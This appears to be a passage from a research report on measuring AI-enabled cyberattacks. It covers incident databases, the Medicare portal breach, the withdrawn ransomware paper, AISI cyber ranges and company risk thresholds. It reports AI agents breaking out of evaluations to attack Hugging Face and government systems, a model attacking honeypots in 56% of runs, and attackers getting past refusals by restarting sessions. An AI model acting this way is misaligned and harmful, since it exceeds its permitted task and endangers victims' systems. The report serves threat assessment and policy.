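The kinds of attack that get reported probably change over time. A phishing email written with a chatbot was news in 2024 and hardly is now, while reporters still write about an attack by a team of agents. The word "autonomous" also attracts more attention than "assisted". Vectra AI's *Five AI attacks the same three blind spots* points out that the security firm Dream had called one attack "near-autonomous", and that most coverage dropped the "near". A person had been involved, and Dream's spokesperson told a reporter that the research had found no evidence of a confirmed breach. A database that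 relied on the coverage could have classed the attack as fully autonomous.

But publishers kept writing about AI-assisted attacks, and the count rose from 67 to 98. Even if AI-run attacks had become twice as visible relative to AI-assisted ones, the real ratio of AI-run to AI-assisted attacks would still have doubled. AI-run attacks therefore very likely make up a larger share of AI attacks than they did in 2025, although the true share may be far from 45%. The figure also doesn't measure the share of all cyberattacks that involve AI, because the database leaves out attacks without it.

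### Estimating the attacks missing from two lists

Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking them and putting them back. They then take a second catch and see how many of those fish have marks. This method, called capture-recapture, can also estimate how many incidents are missing from two lists. If the lists contain *n*₁ and *n*₂ incidents, with *m* on both, the estimated total is

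*N* = *n*₁ × *n*₂ / *m*

Suppose list A has 60 incidents, list B has 50, and 20 are on both. List A contains 40% of the incidents on list B. If the lists are independent, A should also contain about 40% of all incidents, so the total is 60 / 0.4 = 150. The two lists together contain 90 different incidents, which leaves an estimated 60 that neither compiler found.

The method fails if one compiler copies from the other, because copied entries increase the overlap without adding any evidence of how thoroughly either compiler searched.

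| How list B was compiled | List A | List B | On both | Estimated total | Estimated missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independently | 60 | 50 | 20 | 150 | 60 |
| With 20 more entries copied from A | 60 | 70 | 40 | 105 | 15 |
| With everything on A copied | 60 | 90 | 60 | 90 | 0 |

The same 60 incidents are missing in every row, but copying makes the lists look complete.

Incident databases copy a lot from each other. Miessler took 31 entries from other incident databases. MIT's *Incident view* uses a language model to classify reports from the AI Incident Database, so comparing the two would just return the AI Incident Database's total. Databases that don't copy each other may still share a source. The OECD's *Chinese State-Sponsored Hackers Use Anthropic's Claude AI for Autonomous Cyberattacks* (2025) cites a news article for the claim that Claude did 80–90% of the work, but the figure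 comes from Anthropic.

Famous cases cause a similar error. Suppose there are 50 widely reported incidents, each with an 80% chance of appearing on each list, and 400 obscure ones, each with a 5% chance. Each list would have about 60 entries, with about 33 in common. The formula would give a total of about 109, when the true number is 450.

The estimate can also be too high. An AI company is often the only organisation that can see what attackers do with its model, so a list built from AI companies' reports and one built from victims' reports may hardly overlap. If the two lists in the example shared only four incidents, the estimated total would be 750. The estimate also rises when nobody notices that two reports under different names describe the same attack. Few attacks in Miessler's database have more than one publisher, but for these reasons that is not good evidence that a huge number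 are missing.

Even with two independent lists, this method can estimate only the number of incidents that had some chance of appearing on them. If both lists come from published reports, the estimate leaves out attacks that everyone keeps secret. Confidential case files would make a better second list. DLA Piper's *Key takeaways from the S-RM Cyber Incident Insights Report 2026* (2026) notes that S-RM, a firm that helps companies after break-ins, handled more than 800 incidents in 2025. S-RM could check what proportion of its cases with evidence of AI appear in a public database, and publish only that figure.

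### Who gains from publishing

Security firms sell protection, so they benefit when customers worry about AI. Darktrace's *State of AI Cybersecurity 2026* (2026) reports that 87% of security professionals think AI is making malware significantly more sophisticated and successful, then describes how Darktrace's own product deals with the problem. A commercial motive does not make a finding false. Darktrace's three investigations of activity linked to Artex, published in November, deserve more weight than the survey because they included internet addresses that other defenders could check, and because the company expressed only moderate confidence about who was behind the activity in one case.

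AI companies benefit from publishing reports about banned accounts, because the reports show customers and governments that the companies watch for misuse, and suggest that their models are powerful. They have less incentive to report incidents involving their own agents, because doing so can lead to lawsuits and investigations.

California sued OpenAI on 16 November over the attack on Hugging Face. The *Los Angeles Times* reported that the state called the attack a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. OpenAI had let outside investigators examine the incident in unusual detail, and anything it publishes about such cases may now be used against it in court. Lawyers may well advise other AI companies to publish less. But hiding an incident is also legally risky if the facts come out later, so the suit could also encourage companies to notify victims early. The suit's effect on the number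 of published incidents may not be clear for years.

Victims often gain little from publicity. Customers may sue, regulators may investigate, and other attackers may learn that the company is an easy target. The victims of the autumn 2026 campaign against more than 1,200 websites included the farm equipment maker Deere, the appliance company SharkNinja and the engine manufacturer Cummins. Researchers discovered the campaign and Reuters first reported it, according to *Powerful new AI models are behind a growing wave of cyber attacks* (Forlini, 2026).

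Victims disclose an attack sooner when their customers can see the damage. In October, an attacker broke into the accounts of 1.4% of users of OpenCode, an AI programming platform, and some lost as much as $1,700. During the attack, the founder, Dax Raad, wrote publicly that an autonomous AI model had been attacking for 48 hours. Once a breach is public, a victim may even prefer to blame AI, because falling to a powerful new weapon is easier to excuse than failing to change an old password.

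Government agencies may know about many attacks that they can't discuss without exposing an informant, a surveillance method or a police operation. Their incentives also affect when they disclose attacks. An agency that wants companies to fix known weaknesses has a reason to publicise AI attacks, while one that has just been hacked has a reason to wait. The count of published incidents therefore depends on separate decisions, some of which raise it and some of which lower it.

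### The Medicare portal breach

The breach of the Australian Medicare portal shows how long publication can take even when nobody denies the facts. The OpenAI model found a way, without a password, to make the server run instructions sent through a public reporting page. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026) gives most of the dates below and reports that the model reached four government systems in all.

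| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 18 June | The model gains access | 0 |
| Mid-August | OpenAI finds the activity in its records | About 58 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails a public inbox at Services Australia | 84 |
| 11 September | Staff read the email | 85 |
| 15 September | Services Australia informs the national cyber agency | 89 |
| 22 September | Services Australia asks OpenAI for details | 96 |
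| 24 September | The breach is in the news | 98 |

About 60% of the delay came before OpenAI knew about the breach. It found the activity only because the attack on Hugging Face led it to review old records. The portal's owner apparently had not noticed anything. OpenAI then took nearly four weeks to tell the government. It said it had wanted to finish its investigation first, and that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner.

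The last two weeks passed inside the Australian government. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) used officials' emails and texts and found delays there too. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese criticised OpenAI's response. The agent had opened public and non-public files, but officials knew of no access to personal Medicare information.

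One discovery can therefore bring several old incidents to light at once. If a database dates incidents by publication, they look like a sudden wave of attacks. The AI Incident Database dates the Chinese espionage campaign to 13 November 2025, when Anthropic published its findings, although Anthropic had detected it in mid-September.

Counting incidents by the date of the attack causes a different problem, because the most recent months are always incomplete. Suppose 20 publishable attacks occur every month, and publishers report 30% of them by the end of the same month, 60% by the end of the next and 80% by the end of the one after. At the end of November, a database would show 16 attacks for September, 12 for October and 6 for November, so attacks would seem to be falling fast even though their number had not changed.

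Epidemiologists correct for this by dividing each recent count by the share of reports that have usually arrived by then. October's 12 divided by 0.6 gives the true 20. Doing the same for AI hacking would require databases to record when each attack began, was detected and was first published. The correction would also need regular updates, since lawsuits or new reporting rules could change the delays.

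### Surveys of victims

Surveys reach victims who never published anything, but their results depend on what those victims believe. In October 2026, CBS News' *AI linked to 84% of ransomware attacks, new report finds* covered a survey by the security firm Semperis of 1,200 IT and security professionals. Ransomware is software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. Among respondents whose organisations had suffered a ransomware attack, 84% said that the attackers had used AI, although the headline presents this as a share of attacks.

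It is doubtful that so many respondents could tell whether AI took part in an intrusion, since trained investigators with full server records often can't. Some may have recovered prompts or an agent's files, but others may have seen a well-written phishing email and assumed that a chatbot wrote it.

Proofpoint's *2026 AI-Era Ransomware Report* (2026) states that 65% of victims "confirmed" that AI had made the attack more effective. Infosecurity Magazine's *Two-Thirds of Ransomware Victims Say AI Boosted Attack Effectiveness* uses the more accurate word "said". Judging whether AI made an attack more effective is even harder than detecting its use, because the victim would have to know how the attack would have gone without AI.

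Security firms sometimes use equally weak tests. Darktrace found that 33% of the malicious emails it observed in 2025 were longer than 1,000 characters, and took this as a sign of probable AI use. Criminals wrote long emails before chatbots existed, so the figure is weak evidence of AI use without the share from an earlier year, such as 2021, for comparison.

Survey answers also vary for reasons that have little to do with attackers. In Darktrace's survey, 77% of respondents in Japan felt inadequately prepared for AI attacks, compared with 21% in Brazil. Japanese companies are unlikely to be that much worse defended, so the gap may mostly reflect how people in the two countries answer such questions. Surveys are useful for learning what security staff worry about and plan to buy, but they are poor evidence of how often attackers use AI.

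### The withdrawn ransomware paper

The best-known failed attempt to count AI-enabled attacks is an April 2025 working paper by researchers at the MIT Sloan School of Management and staff of Safe Security, a company that sells cyber risk software. *Rethinking the Cybersecurity Arms Race* (Siegel, Zeijlemaker and colleagues, 2025) examined 2,811 ransomware attacks from 2023 and 2024 and attributed 2,272 of them (80.83%) to "AI-enabled" attackers. Its summary stated that AI "drives" 80% of ransomware attacks.

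The paper lists eight ransomware groups with their number of attacks, led by LockBit with 815 and RansomHub with 548. The eight numbers add up to exactly 2,272, the paper's total for AI-enabled attacks. Siegel and colleagues therefore counted every attack by a group as AI-enabled once they had decided that the group used AI. The precise-looking 80.83% depends on eight yes-or-no decisions. If LockBit's attacks were not counted as AI-enabled, the figure would fall to 52%, and if RansomHub's were also not counted, it would fall to 32%.

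The evidence for those decisions was poor. For Akira, which accounts for 314 attacks, the paper cites a web page whose title describes the group as "poised" to launch AI-driven attacks in 2025. A prediction about 2025 isn't evidence that Akira used AI in 2023 or 2024. The paper also gives WannaCry and NotPetya, two worms from 2017, as examples of AI-powered attacks, although both spread by following fixed code. The evidence for FunkSec is better. Miessler's database also includes the group and describes it as having used AI for help. If the paper had counted only FunkSec's 74 attacks, the share would have been 2.6%.

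The press made the claim stronger. In September 2025, *When Ransomware Meets AI* (Sivesind, 2025) reported that AI had "powered" more than 2,272 attacks and that attackers were deploying autonomous agents. *Artificial Intelligence Used in 80% of Ransomware Attacks* (Rosenquist, 2025) repeated the 80% figure in its headline. Neither article provided independent support, but a count of publishers making the claim would have reached three.

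Kevin Beaumont, who also criticised Anthropic's report on the espionage campaign, called the paper "almost complete nonsense". He monitors many of the groups it names and said it offered no evidence that they used AI. Marcus Hutchins, the researcher who stopped WannaCry, laughed at the title and harder at the methods, according to TechRadar's *Well, that is awkward*. He objected that the paper counted any group that used AI for any purpose, and that it never explained how its authors had established that a group used AI.

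MIT Sloan removed the paper from its site and said it was being updated. Techzine's *Report on AI-driven ransomware gave misleading picture* adds that the school gave the accompanying blog post a more neutral title. Siegel replied that the paper's main points were that attackers' use of AI in ransomware was increasing, that somebody should find a way to measure it, and that companies could prepare. Those points are reasonable, but they don't support the 80% figure.

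### The sceptics and the evidence of 2026

Beaumont and Hutchins were right about the paper, and Miessler's database supports them for the period it covers. The paper described AI as automating "entire attack sequences", but AI did the attack work in none of the database's 32 published attacks from 2023 and 2024. Sceptics also worry that exaggerated claims distract companies from ordinary weaknesses. Sophos' *The State of Ransomware 2026* (2026) lists malicious email as the leading technical cause of ransomware attacks, at 26%.

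Later evidence contradicts the broader view that AI hacking is mostly marketing. In 2026, investigators recovered agents' instructions and session logs, the FBI examined Artex installations that attackers controlled, and researchers found the control panels of the campaign that breached about 100 websites. Jessica Ji of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told Forlini that autonomous attacks were becoming more common, mainly because AI tools had become "meaningfully better" at programming and at using other software.

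Help Net Security's *Attackers turn to AI for help identifying files worth stealing* reports that Gambit Security found a suspected ransomware operator had used Claude Code during intrusions into six organisations. This is direct evidence of AI use in ransomware attacks, which the withdrawn paper only assumed, but it covers one operator rather than 80% of attacks.

The sceptics' point about familiar techniques has held up better. THE Journal's *Studies Suggest AI Is Accelerating Familiar Cyber Attacks* (2026) covers research released around the Black Hat security conference in August, which found that AI was increasing the speed and scale of attacks without replacing existing methods. Ordinary defences therefore remain useful against AI attacks, but that is no reason to dismiss the attacks, because an old technique can do far more damage when one person can use it against 1,200 websites.

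Nobody has yet produced a credible replacement for the 80% figure. Firms that respond to break-ins could produce one by checking every case for evidence of AI, including those where nobody suspects it, and publishing how many had strong evidence, weak evidence or none. The results would cover only those firms' clients, but they would show the share of cases with evidence of AI, which Miessler's totals do not, and unlike the surveys they would not depend on victims' guesses.

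## Whether field signals come before or after laboratory results

Laboratory results should come before field evidence, because testers can try a model before its release, whereas a field case becomes public only after an attacker has used the model, someone has noticed, and an investigator has written it up. The table compares the two for four abilities, and lists network intrusion both with and without human help. The laboratory dates come from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), which has tracked models' hacking skills since 2023. Other laboratories may have demonstrated some of these abilities earlier.

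| Ability | First AISI result | First credible field case | Case published |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploiting flaws in single systems | April 2025 at the earliest, for expert-level tasks | Chinese espionage campaign, September 2025 | 13 November 2025 |
| Multi-step network intrusion, with people approving key steps | No test published | The same campaign | 13 November 2025 |
| Multi-step network intrusion, without human help | April 2026 | OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face, July 2026 | By August 2026 |
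| Campaign against many targets | No test published | Extortion of up to 17 or more organisations, by August 2025 | August 2025 |
| Taking over a hardened network | By November 2026 | None confirmed | – |

Laboratory results came about three months before field evidence for unaided intrusion, and they are also ahead for hardened networks. Field evidence came first for intrusions in which people approved a few key steps. Anthropic published the espionage case five months before any model finished AISI's simulated attack on a whole company network. Only field evidence exists for campaigns against many targets, because each AISI simulation contains a single organisation.

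The Hugging Face agents came from a test, and no attacker was directing them. By mid-November 2026, seven months after AISI's result, Google had reported the first fully automated attack by hackers. Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) mentions suspected Chinese state attackers who had reportedly used autonomous tools against several government bodies in an Asian country by mid-August. If that report is right, the laboratory result preceded real attacks by about four months.

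New evidence can only move these dates earlier. An old intrusion may still come to light, as the Medicare breach did, and a model may have an ability for months before anyone builds a test that can detect it.

### AISI's practice networks

AISI's simpler tests are tasks that each require one skill, such as finding a flaw in a program. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, the best models of early 2024 could barely complete the beginner-level tasks, and no model completed an expert-level one before April 2025. Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, succeeded at expert-level tasks 73% of the time.

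A real intrusion combines many such skills, so AISI also builds cyber ranges, simulated networks that a model has to attack from start to finish. One of them, The Last Ones, has about 20 machines and begins after an attacker has gained access to the network. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes the attack as 32 steps in nine groups, ending with the theft of data from a protected database. AISI estimates that an expert would need about 20 hours.

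| Model | The Last Ones | Zero Energy |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 16 of 32 steps on average | – |
| Claude Mythos Preview, first version | 22 steps on average; finished 3 of 10 runs | – |
| Claude Mythos Preview, later version | Finished 6 of 10 runs | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | – | Finished no runs |
| GPT-6 Astra | – | Finished all 11 valid runs |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | – | Finished all 12 runs |

The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reports that the later Mythos Preview succeeded in six of ten attempts. The first version succeeded in three, but this is weak evidence of improvement, because two equally good versions could differ by at least that much in about a quarter of such comparisons. The later version also finished Cooling Tower, a range about industrial systems on which the first version had got stuck, and this is clearer evidence. Digital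 Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 became the second model to finish one of the ranges, so the advance was not limited to Anthropic.

The Last Ones contains planted weaknesses and no defenders. AISI then spent five months building Zero Energy, which has stronger defences and no planted way in. It imitates a research company with separate Windows networks for its offices, administrators and researchers. A model starts without a password and must gain administrative control of the research network. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, quotes AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete: "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer." GPT-6.2 Astra's median successful run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, and its fastest took just over five hours and cost about $50.

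Several conditions made the task easier than a real attack. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, that no security team was watching, and that one Windows protection was off because it worked badly in the simulation. A misconfigured router also let the models reach internal services sooner than AISI had intended. But AISI thought a better harness, a larger budget or human guidance could improve the results.

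GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all twelve runs, which puts its true success rate on this network above 78%, with 95% confidence. The runs are much weaker evidence about other networks, because they all attacked the same one. The NCSC, quoted by KBY Technologies, responded that the result "should not be read as proof" that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation. But the agency thought it "possible – perhaps likely" that the latest models could compromise some British company networks, particularly those that fall short of its basic standards.

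### Booz Allen's ranking and the effect of a harness

AISI ran The Last Ones with a simple agent, which reasons, acts and reads the result in a loop. Booz Allen used an even simpler setup for its September 2026 ranking, with almost no supporting software. Each of the 18 models it tested, nine American and nine Chinese, had a machine from which to issue commands one at a time. Half of the score was for finding software flaws, and half was for progress through an intrusion. Constantin reports that the firm measured progress from network records rather than from the models' own claims, which avoids counting break-ins that never happened.

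CBINEWS's *最多半年，多款大模型将达到 Mythos 同等的武器化能力* (2026) reports scores of 80 for Claude Mythos, 49 for Grok-4.5, 46 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 13 for Claude Sonnet. Mythos took control of the network on every attempt when it had a stolen employee password, and it was the only model to get into the network without one. Claude Sonnet matched Mythos when Booz Allen connected it to an attack harness.

This helps explain why field evidence came first in 2025. The espionage group had its own harness and human supervision, so a model that would have stalled partway through an AISI range could still carry out most of a real intrusion. Anyone relying on unaided test results in the summer of 2025 would have expected such a campaign to come later than it did.

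One model with one harness is weak evidence that a harness can always close a gap that large. Booz Allen also stands to gain from alarming results, because it is a defence contractor and its report urges the United States to speed up work on AI for cyber attack and defence. The firm has since tested newer models and revised the ranking, so the September scores are out of date. Its broader conclusion, that the harness, tools and autonomy matter as well as the model, fits the FBI's finding that attackers with Artex mostly used cheap models.

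### What the NCSC's statements measured

Four statements about AI hacking in Britain appeared within ten weeks. A reader who skims them might conclude that nothing was happening until early November, when a wave of attacks began.

| Date in 2026 | Statement | What it concerns |
|---|---|---|
| 22 September | No rise in attacks comparable to the record number of software fixes | All cyberattacks |
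| 3 November | No rise in exploitation to match the rise in discovered flaws | All exploitation of flaws |
| 24 November | "A marked rise" since September, with no novel weaknesses | Attacks that involve AI |
| 1 December | "A significant step up in cyber capability" | What models can do in a test |

The first two are a reporter's summaries rather than the agency's own words. The second comes from Martin (2026), *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, an article about the NCSC's annual report that attributes the observation to unnamed experts. The last two come from posts by NCSC staff, and the later post is *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (NCSC, 2026).

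The November statements are compatible because they concern different things. AI was helping software makers find many flaws, and experts were looking for a matching rise in exploitation. The attacks in the post of 24 November used weaknesses that organisations could have fixed long before. Attackers could therefore switch to AI agents without using newly discovered flaws. In mid-September, Sanabria (2026) similarly reported in *There’s now a Cyber Weapon Index* having seen attackers use AI to carry out parts of attacks, but no increase in the use of flaws unknown to the software's maker. Sanabria guessed that old flaws were still "keeping attackers well fed".

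If the rise began in September, the public learned of it between 55 and 84 days later. Some of that delay is unavoidable, because victims have to notice an attack and report it, and the agency then needs enough cases to tell a trend from chance. Suppose it normally hears of three AI-run attacks a month and the true rate doubles to six. Even at the old rate, there is about an 8% chance of six or more cases in a month, so a careful analyst would wait. After two months with 12 cases in total, the chance of seeing 12 or more at the old rate is 2%. Recognising a doubling from such a low level therefore takes about two months, not counting the time needed to write the report. If the agency normally heard of 30 cases a month, one month would be enough.

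The delay affects how people should read the agency's forecasts. On 3 November its chief executive, Richard Horne, warned of a "real prospect of an unprecedented rise" in cyber incidents in the coming months. By the agency's later account, AI-assisted attacks had already been rising for five to nine weeks. This was not necessarily a mistake, since Horne was speaking of incidents of every kind and an annual report takes time to prepare. But a company that relied on the speech for advance warning of AI attacks would have received it weeks after the rise began.

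### Why attackers don't match the laboratory

AISI can test the strongest models before release and with safeguards switched off. Most attackers have to choose between a closed model, whose developer may detect them, and a less capable open-weight model. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts open-weight models four to seven months behind closed ones, down from six to ten months for models released through most of 2025. GLM-5.2, the best open-weight model at the time of the test, got about as far on The Last Ones as Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. Attackers can narrow the gap by buying access to closed models from illegal resellers, which the NCSC's November post mentions as one of their main sources.

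Cost gives attackers another reason not to use the strongest model. AISI estimated that a full-length run on The Last Ones cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6 but only $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. On Zero Energy, GPT-6.2 Astra's median successful run cost $168. Even if Astra always succeeded, DeepSeek would cost less per victim as long as it got into more than about one target in 140. If it got into one in 20, each break-in would cost about $24. This calculation is rough, because the two ranges differ and real attacks vary in length, but it shows why an attacker who can choose among thousands of weakly defended websites has little use for the best model. The same reasoning doesn't apply to a spy who needs to get into one particular network.

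Eric Loui of CrowdStrike told Johnson that the firm tracks dozens of groups that increasingly delegate decisions to AI agents. Many of them use older models whose safeguards are easy to overcome, and if a model refuses, they start a new session and try again. Sanabria's rule of thumb is that attackers do no extra work unless forced to. As long as old weaknesses remain open, the models attackers use will reflect how well their victims are defended more than what AI can do.

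Secrecy affects the comparison differently, because it hides abilities that attackers do use. Johnson reports that analysts see hackers building new malware for each victim, which makes it harder to link one attack to another. A state agency that patiently ran a strong model on its own machines, with a private harness, might leave almost nothing for analysts to recognise. The lack of a field case for hardened networks in the first table is therefore weak evidence that nobody has used AI to hack one. There is also little evidence that somebody has, since attackers who succeed with old methods have no need to reveal better ones.

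### Warning of capability and warning of spread

An early warning about AI hacking can mean two things. A capability warning is evidence that AI can now do something it could not before. A spread warning is evidence that more attackers are doing something already known to be possible.

New capabilities usually appear late in field data, because an attacker must first use them and be caught. Investigators may also record a new capability under an existing category. Anthropic classified 13,873 observations of malicious activity with ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attack techniques, and all of them fitted existing categories, so anyone monitoring only those categories would have found nothing new. But the catalogue had no entry for an AI that runs a whole attack or changes its plan without human intervention, which distinguished the most dangerous cases.

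Laboratory results usually come first, but field signals can precede them when attacks involve conditions that laboratories have not tested. The 2025 campaigns showed what a model could do with a good harness and a person making occasional decisions. At Hugging Face, hundreds of agents worked together through a message board that nobody had meant to give them. Testers can learn from a field report about an ability they overlooked, but only after somebody has been attacked.

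Laboratory results can also support a rough forecast of spread. GPT-6.2 Astra came out in mid-November 2026. If open-weight models stay four to seven months behind, an open-weight model with similar hacking skills would appear between mid-March and mid-June 2027, which fits the NCSC's expectation that this will happen during 2027. AISI measured the gap before any open-weight model had matched the large jumps of April 2026, and cautions that its result does not predict whether they will. The forecast also covers only when attackers could first have the ability without supervision, not when they will use it.

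Events in 2026 show how such a forecast can be right partly for the wrong reason. In June, two months after the Mythos Preview result, the Five Eyes intelligence alliance warned that AI would transform hacking and that "the timeline is not years, it is months." The rise that the NCSC later reported began about three months after this warning. But the attackers were mostly using older, cheaper models, and the change was that free frameworks such as Artex had made those models easy to use. *AI's 'middle class' has gotten dramatically better at hacking* (Johnson, 2026) came closer to what happened. In mid-August, it described researchers' growing worry about cheap, efficient models while the strongest ones dominated the news.

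Field data can give useful lead time on a tool's spread. New Artex consoles were appearing much faster by the end of September than in August, but researchers established this only later, from stored scans. If someone had counted the consoles every week, they would have seen the increase nearly two months before the NCSC's post. More installations don't necessarily mean more attacks, but such an increase is reason enough for an agency to ask investigators working with recent victims to look for the tool.

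Even a late warning that attacks are spreading can come before most of the harm. Suppose AI-run attacks began to rise at the start of September and doubled every month. By 24 November, when the warning was posted, the monthly rate would have been nearly seven times its starting level. If the doubling had continued for three more months, almost nine in ten of all the attacks between September and late February would have come after the warning. If the rate had instead stayed at its November level, about three-quarters would have come after it. Organisations that fixed their known weaknesses on the day of the post could have avoided many of these later attacks.

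This reasoning depends on some early cases doing limited damage. It fails when a group develops an ability in secret and uses it once, for example against a power grid, because there is no spread to observe before the attack. In that case, only laboratory tests can give any warning, and they can show no more than that such an attack has become possible.

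## How field signals can feed risk thresholds and law

An organisation that learned in late November 2026 that AI-assisted attacks were rising could fix its known weaknesses. It is less obvious how AI developers and governments should respond. The largest American developers have published thresholds at which they will add safeguards or stop work, and several laws require companies to report incidents. These thresholds and laws mostly concern what a model can do or how much damage an incident has caused, but many field signals show only that more attackers are using AI.

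### The companies' cyber thresholds

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two hacking thresholds, High and Critical. A model is High if it removes the bottlenecks that keep attackers from scaling up, for example by running whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets. It is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help. It is also Critical if it can invent and carry out a new kind of attack on such targets, given only a broad goal.

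OpenAI must have strong safeguards in place before it releases a model rated High. A model rated Critical also needs them during development, and OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified those safeguards.

The ratings start with automated laboratory tests of each model, with preset scores that suggest it may have reached a threshold. An internal committee reviews the results and can ask for more evidence, such as assessments by outside experts, before OpenAI's leaders decide. The committee considers the "totality of available evidence", which could include evidence from a real attack, but the only example given is whether the tests were sound.

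Field evidence has a clearer role after a model's release. OpenAI promises to check any reasonable evidence that its safeguards aren't working and to review those safeguards. It also promises to monitor new ways of drawing out a model's abilities and to reassess its tests as needed. A report that criminals had built a much better harness could therefore lead to new tests of an old model, but these wouldn't be automatic.

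OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company meets Californian and European law. It repeats the two thresholds in almost the same words, as Tiers 2 and 3, but is more explicit about field evidence. Risk assessments can draw on monitoring after release and on investigations of serious incidents, and threat intelligence helps OpenAI decide whether it needs more safeguards. OpenAI must also record the foreseeable conditions under which its reasons for accepting a risk would no longer hold. A field signal would be a good condition to include. For example, OpenAI could write that it will reconsider a release if investigators confirm three break-ins by the model at organisations that had fixed their known weaknesses.

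Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets a single cyber threshold for Google DeepMind's models. A model reaches the threshold if the help it gives attackers with high-impact attacks adds expected harm on a severe scale, compared with a world without generative AI. Because this definition concerns harm rather than a list of tasks, data on real attacks are more directly relevant to it than to OpenAI's thresholds.

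Tests are central to Google's process, but it also sets an "alert threshold" meant to give warning before a model reaches the main threshold. The alert can be based on expert opinion and other information as well as test results. Google decides whether to fully reassess a later version of a model based on how much more capable it has become, not on what attackers have done with the earlier version. But incidents after release can change the safeguards and the safety case, the written argument that the remaining risk is acceptable.

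Anthropic has no equivalent threshold. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect on 8 July, lists four thresholds: two for chemical and biological weapons, one for misaligned AI in high-stakes settings and one for automated research. Hacking could still matter under the last two, for instance if a model broke out of a test to sabotage its developer's work. But many ordinary break-ins by criminals using Claude would not cross any of them. Anthropic deals with such misuse in other ways, including through its usage policy and account bans.

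| Company | Cyber threshold | What field evidence can do |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Two levels, defined by what a model can do | Count towards a rating, and prompt a review of safeguards |
| Google | One level, defined by expected harm | Contribute to an early alert, and change safeguards after release |
| Anthropic | None in its main policy | Inform its regular risk reports, if they cover hacking |

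Field evidence can therefore influence decisions at all three companies, but none of their thresholds depends on a stated number of incidents. Outsiders can't tell in advance how many attacks would make a company act.

### OpenAI's rating of Astra

OpenAI's decisions about Astra, later released as GPT-6 Astra, show the difference between test results and incidents. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could no longer rule out that the model was Critical, based on test results and expert assessments. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, confirmed the model's Critical rating, the first at that level.

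All the evidence given for the rating came from tests. Astra scored 100% on a benchmark that measures whether a model can write attack code for known flaws. Astra might have seen those flaws in training, so OpenAI built a second benchmark from 20 serious flaws made public more recently. While working on that benchmark, Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. Experts then gave Astra a hardened browser, and it built an attack that ran commands on the computer when someone opened a web page file.

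The July attack on Hugging Face was one of two reasons OpenAI slowed down, along with the early Astra results, according to the company's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). The attack counted even though Astra took no part in it and it was therefore not evidence about Astra's abilities. OpenAI paused some training of its latest models for two weeks, isolated its research computers more strictly and extended its monitoring. If that monitoring detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

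The incident also led to a new laboratory test. OpenAI added honeypots to the hardest tasks from the evaluation that had gone wrong, to see whether a model would attack the surrounding systems instead of doing its task. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 56% of runs with its production safeguards off, and Astra did so in none. Field evidence can therefore improve the tests for a risk threshold even when it doesn't show that a model has crossed that threshold.

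The case also shows how much discretion the rules leave to OpenAI. The 2025 framework calls for a halt in development until OpenAI has specified safeguards for Critical models. OpenAI held back its largest training run until 28 August but continued smaller-scale work under stricter controls. OpenAI itself decides when its new requirements became good enough to count as that specification, and therefore whether it complied. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported on 18 August that the company was rewriting the framework.

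### What a field signal can be used for

A field signal can help a company reclassify a model, check a forecast that misuse would be rare, or decide to start defensive measures.

Reclassifying a model requires the most detailed evidence, but one real intrusion can show that a model has an ability the tests missed. Investigators would have to know which model and harness the attacker used, what people contributed, and how well defended the victim was. The Chinese espionage campaign of 2025 would be a borderline case under OpenAI's definition of High. Anthropic knew the model and had the logs, but people approved several key steps, and the public report doesn't establish how well defended the victims were. A honeypot session would be much weaker evidence, because the honeypot's owner designed it to be easy to enter.

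Checking a forecast of misuse requires counting cases. Suppose a company releases a model because it expects its investigators to confirm an average of two serious hacking cases per quarter, and they confirm seven in the first. If the forecast were right, the chance of seven or more would be about 0.5%, so the company should reconsider its safeguards. The company has to write down its forecast before release, because otherwise it can describe almost any result as the low level of misuse it expected.

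A low count is harder to interpret. Two confirmed cases could mean two attackers, or 20 if the company detects only one in ten. Google's framework allows weaker safeguards if data suggest that attempted misuse of models at the threshold is unlikely. This is reasonable in principle, but if attackers avoid a model because its safeguards are strong, the company will record few attempts and might then weaken the safeguards that kept attackers away. Data from before a model's release don't solve this, because they come from less capable models that attackers may have used for other purposes.

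Defensive measures need the least evidence. A company that hears that attackers are exploiting an old flaw in its software should install the fix without waiting to learn which AI model they use or whether they are people. An AI developer can ask for more proof of identity from new customers who want to do security testing. OpenAI already makes Astra refuse a wider range of hacking requests from accounts it considers higher-risk. It can reverse a measure like this within days if the signal was wrong.

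### When the signal names no model

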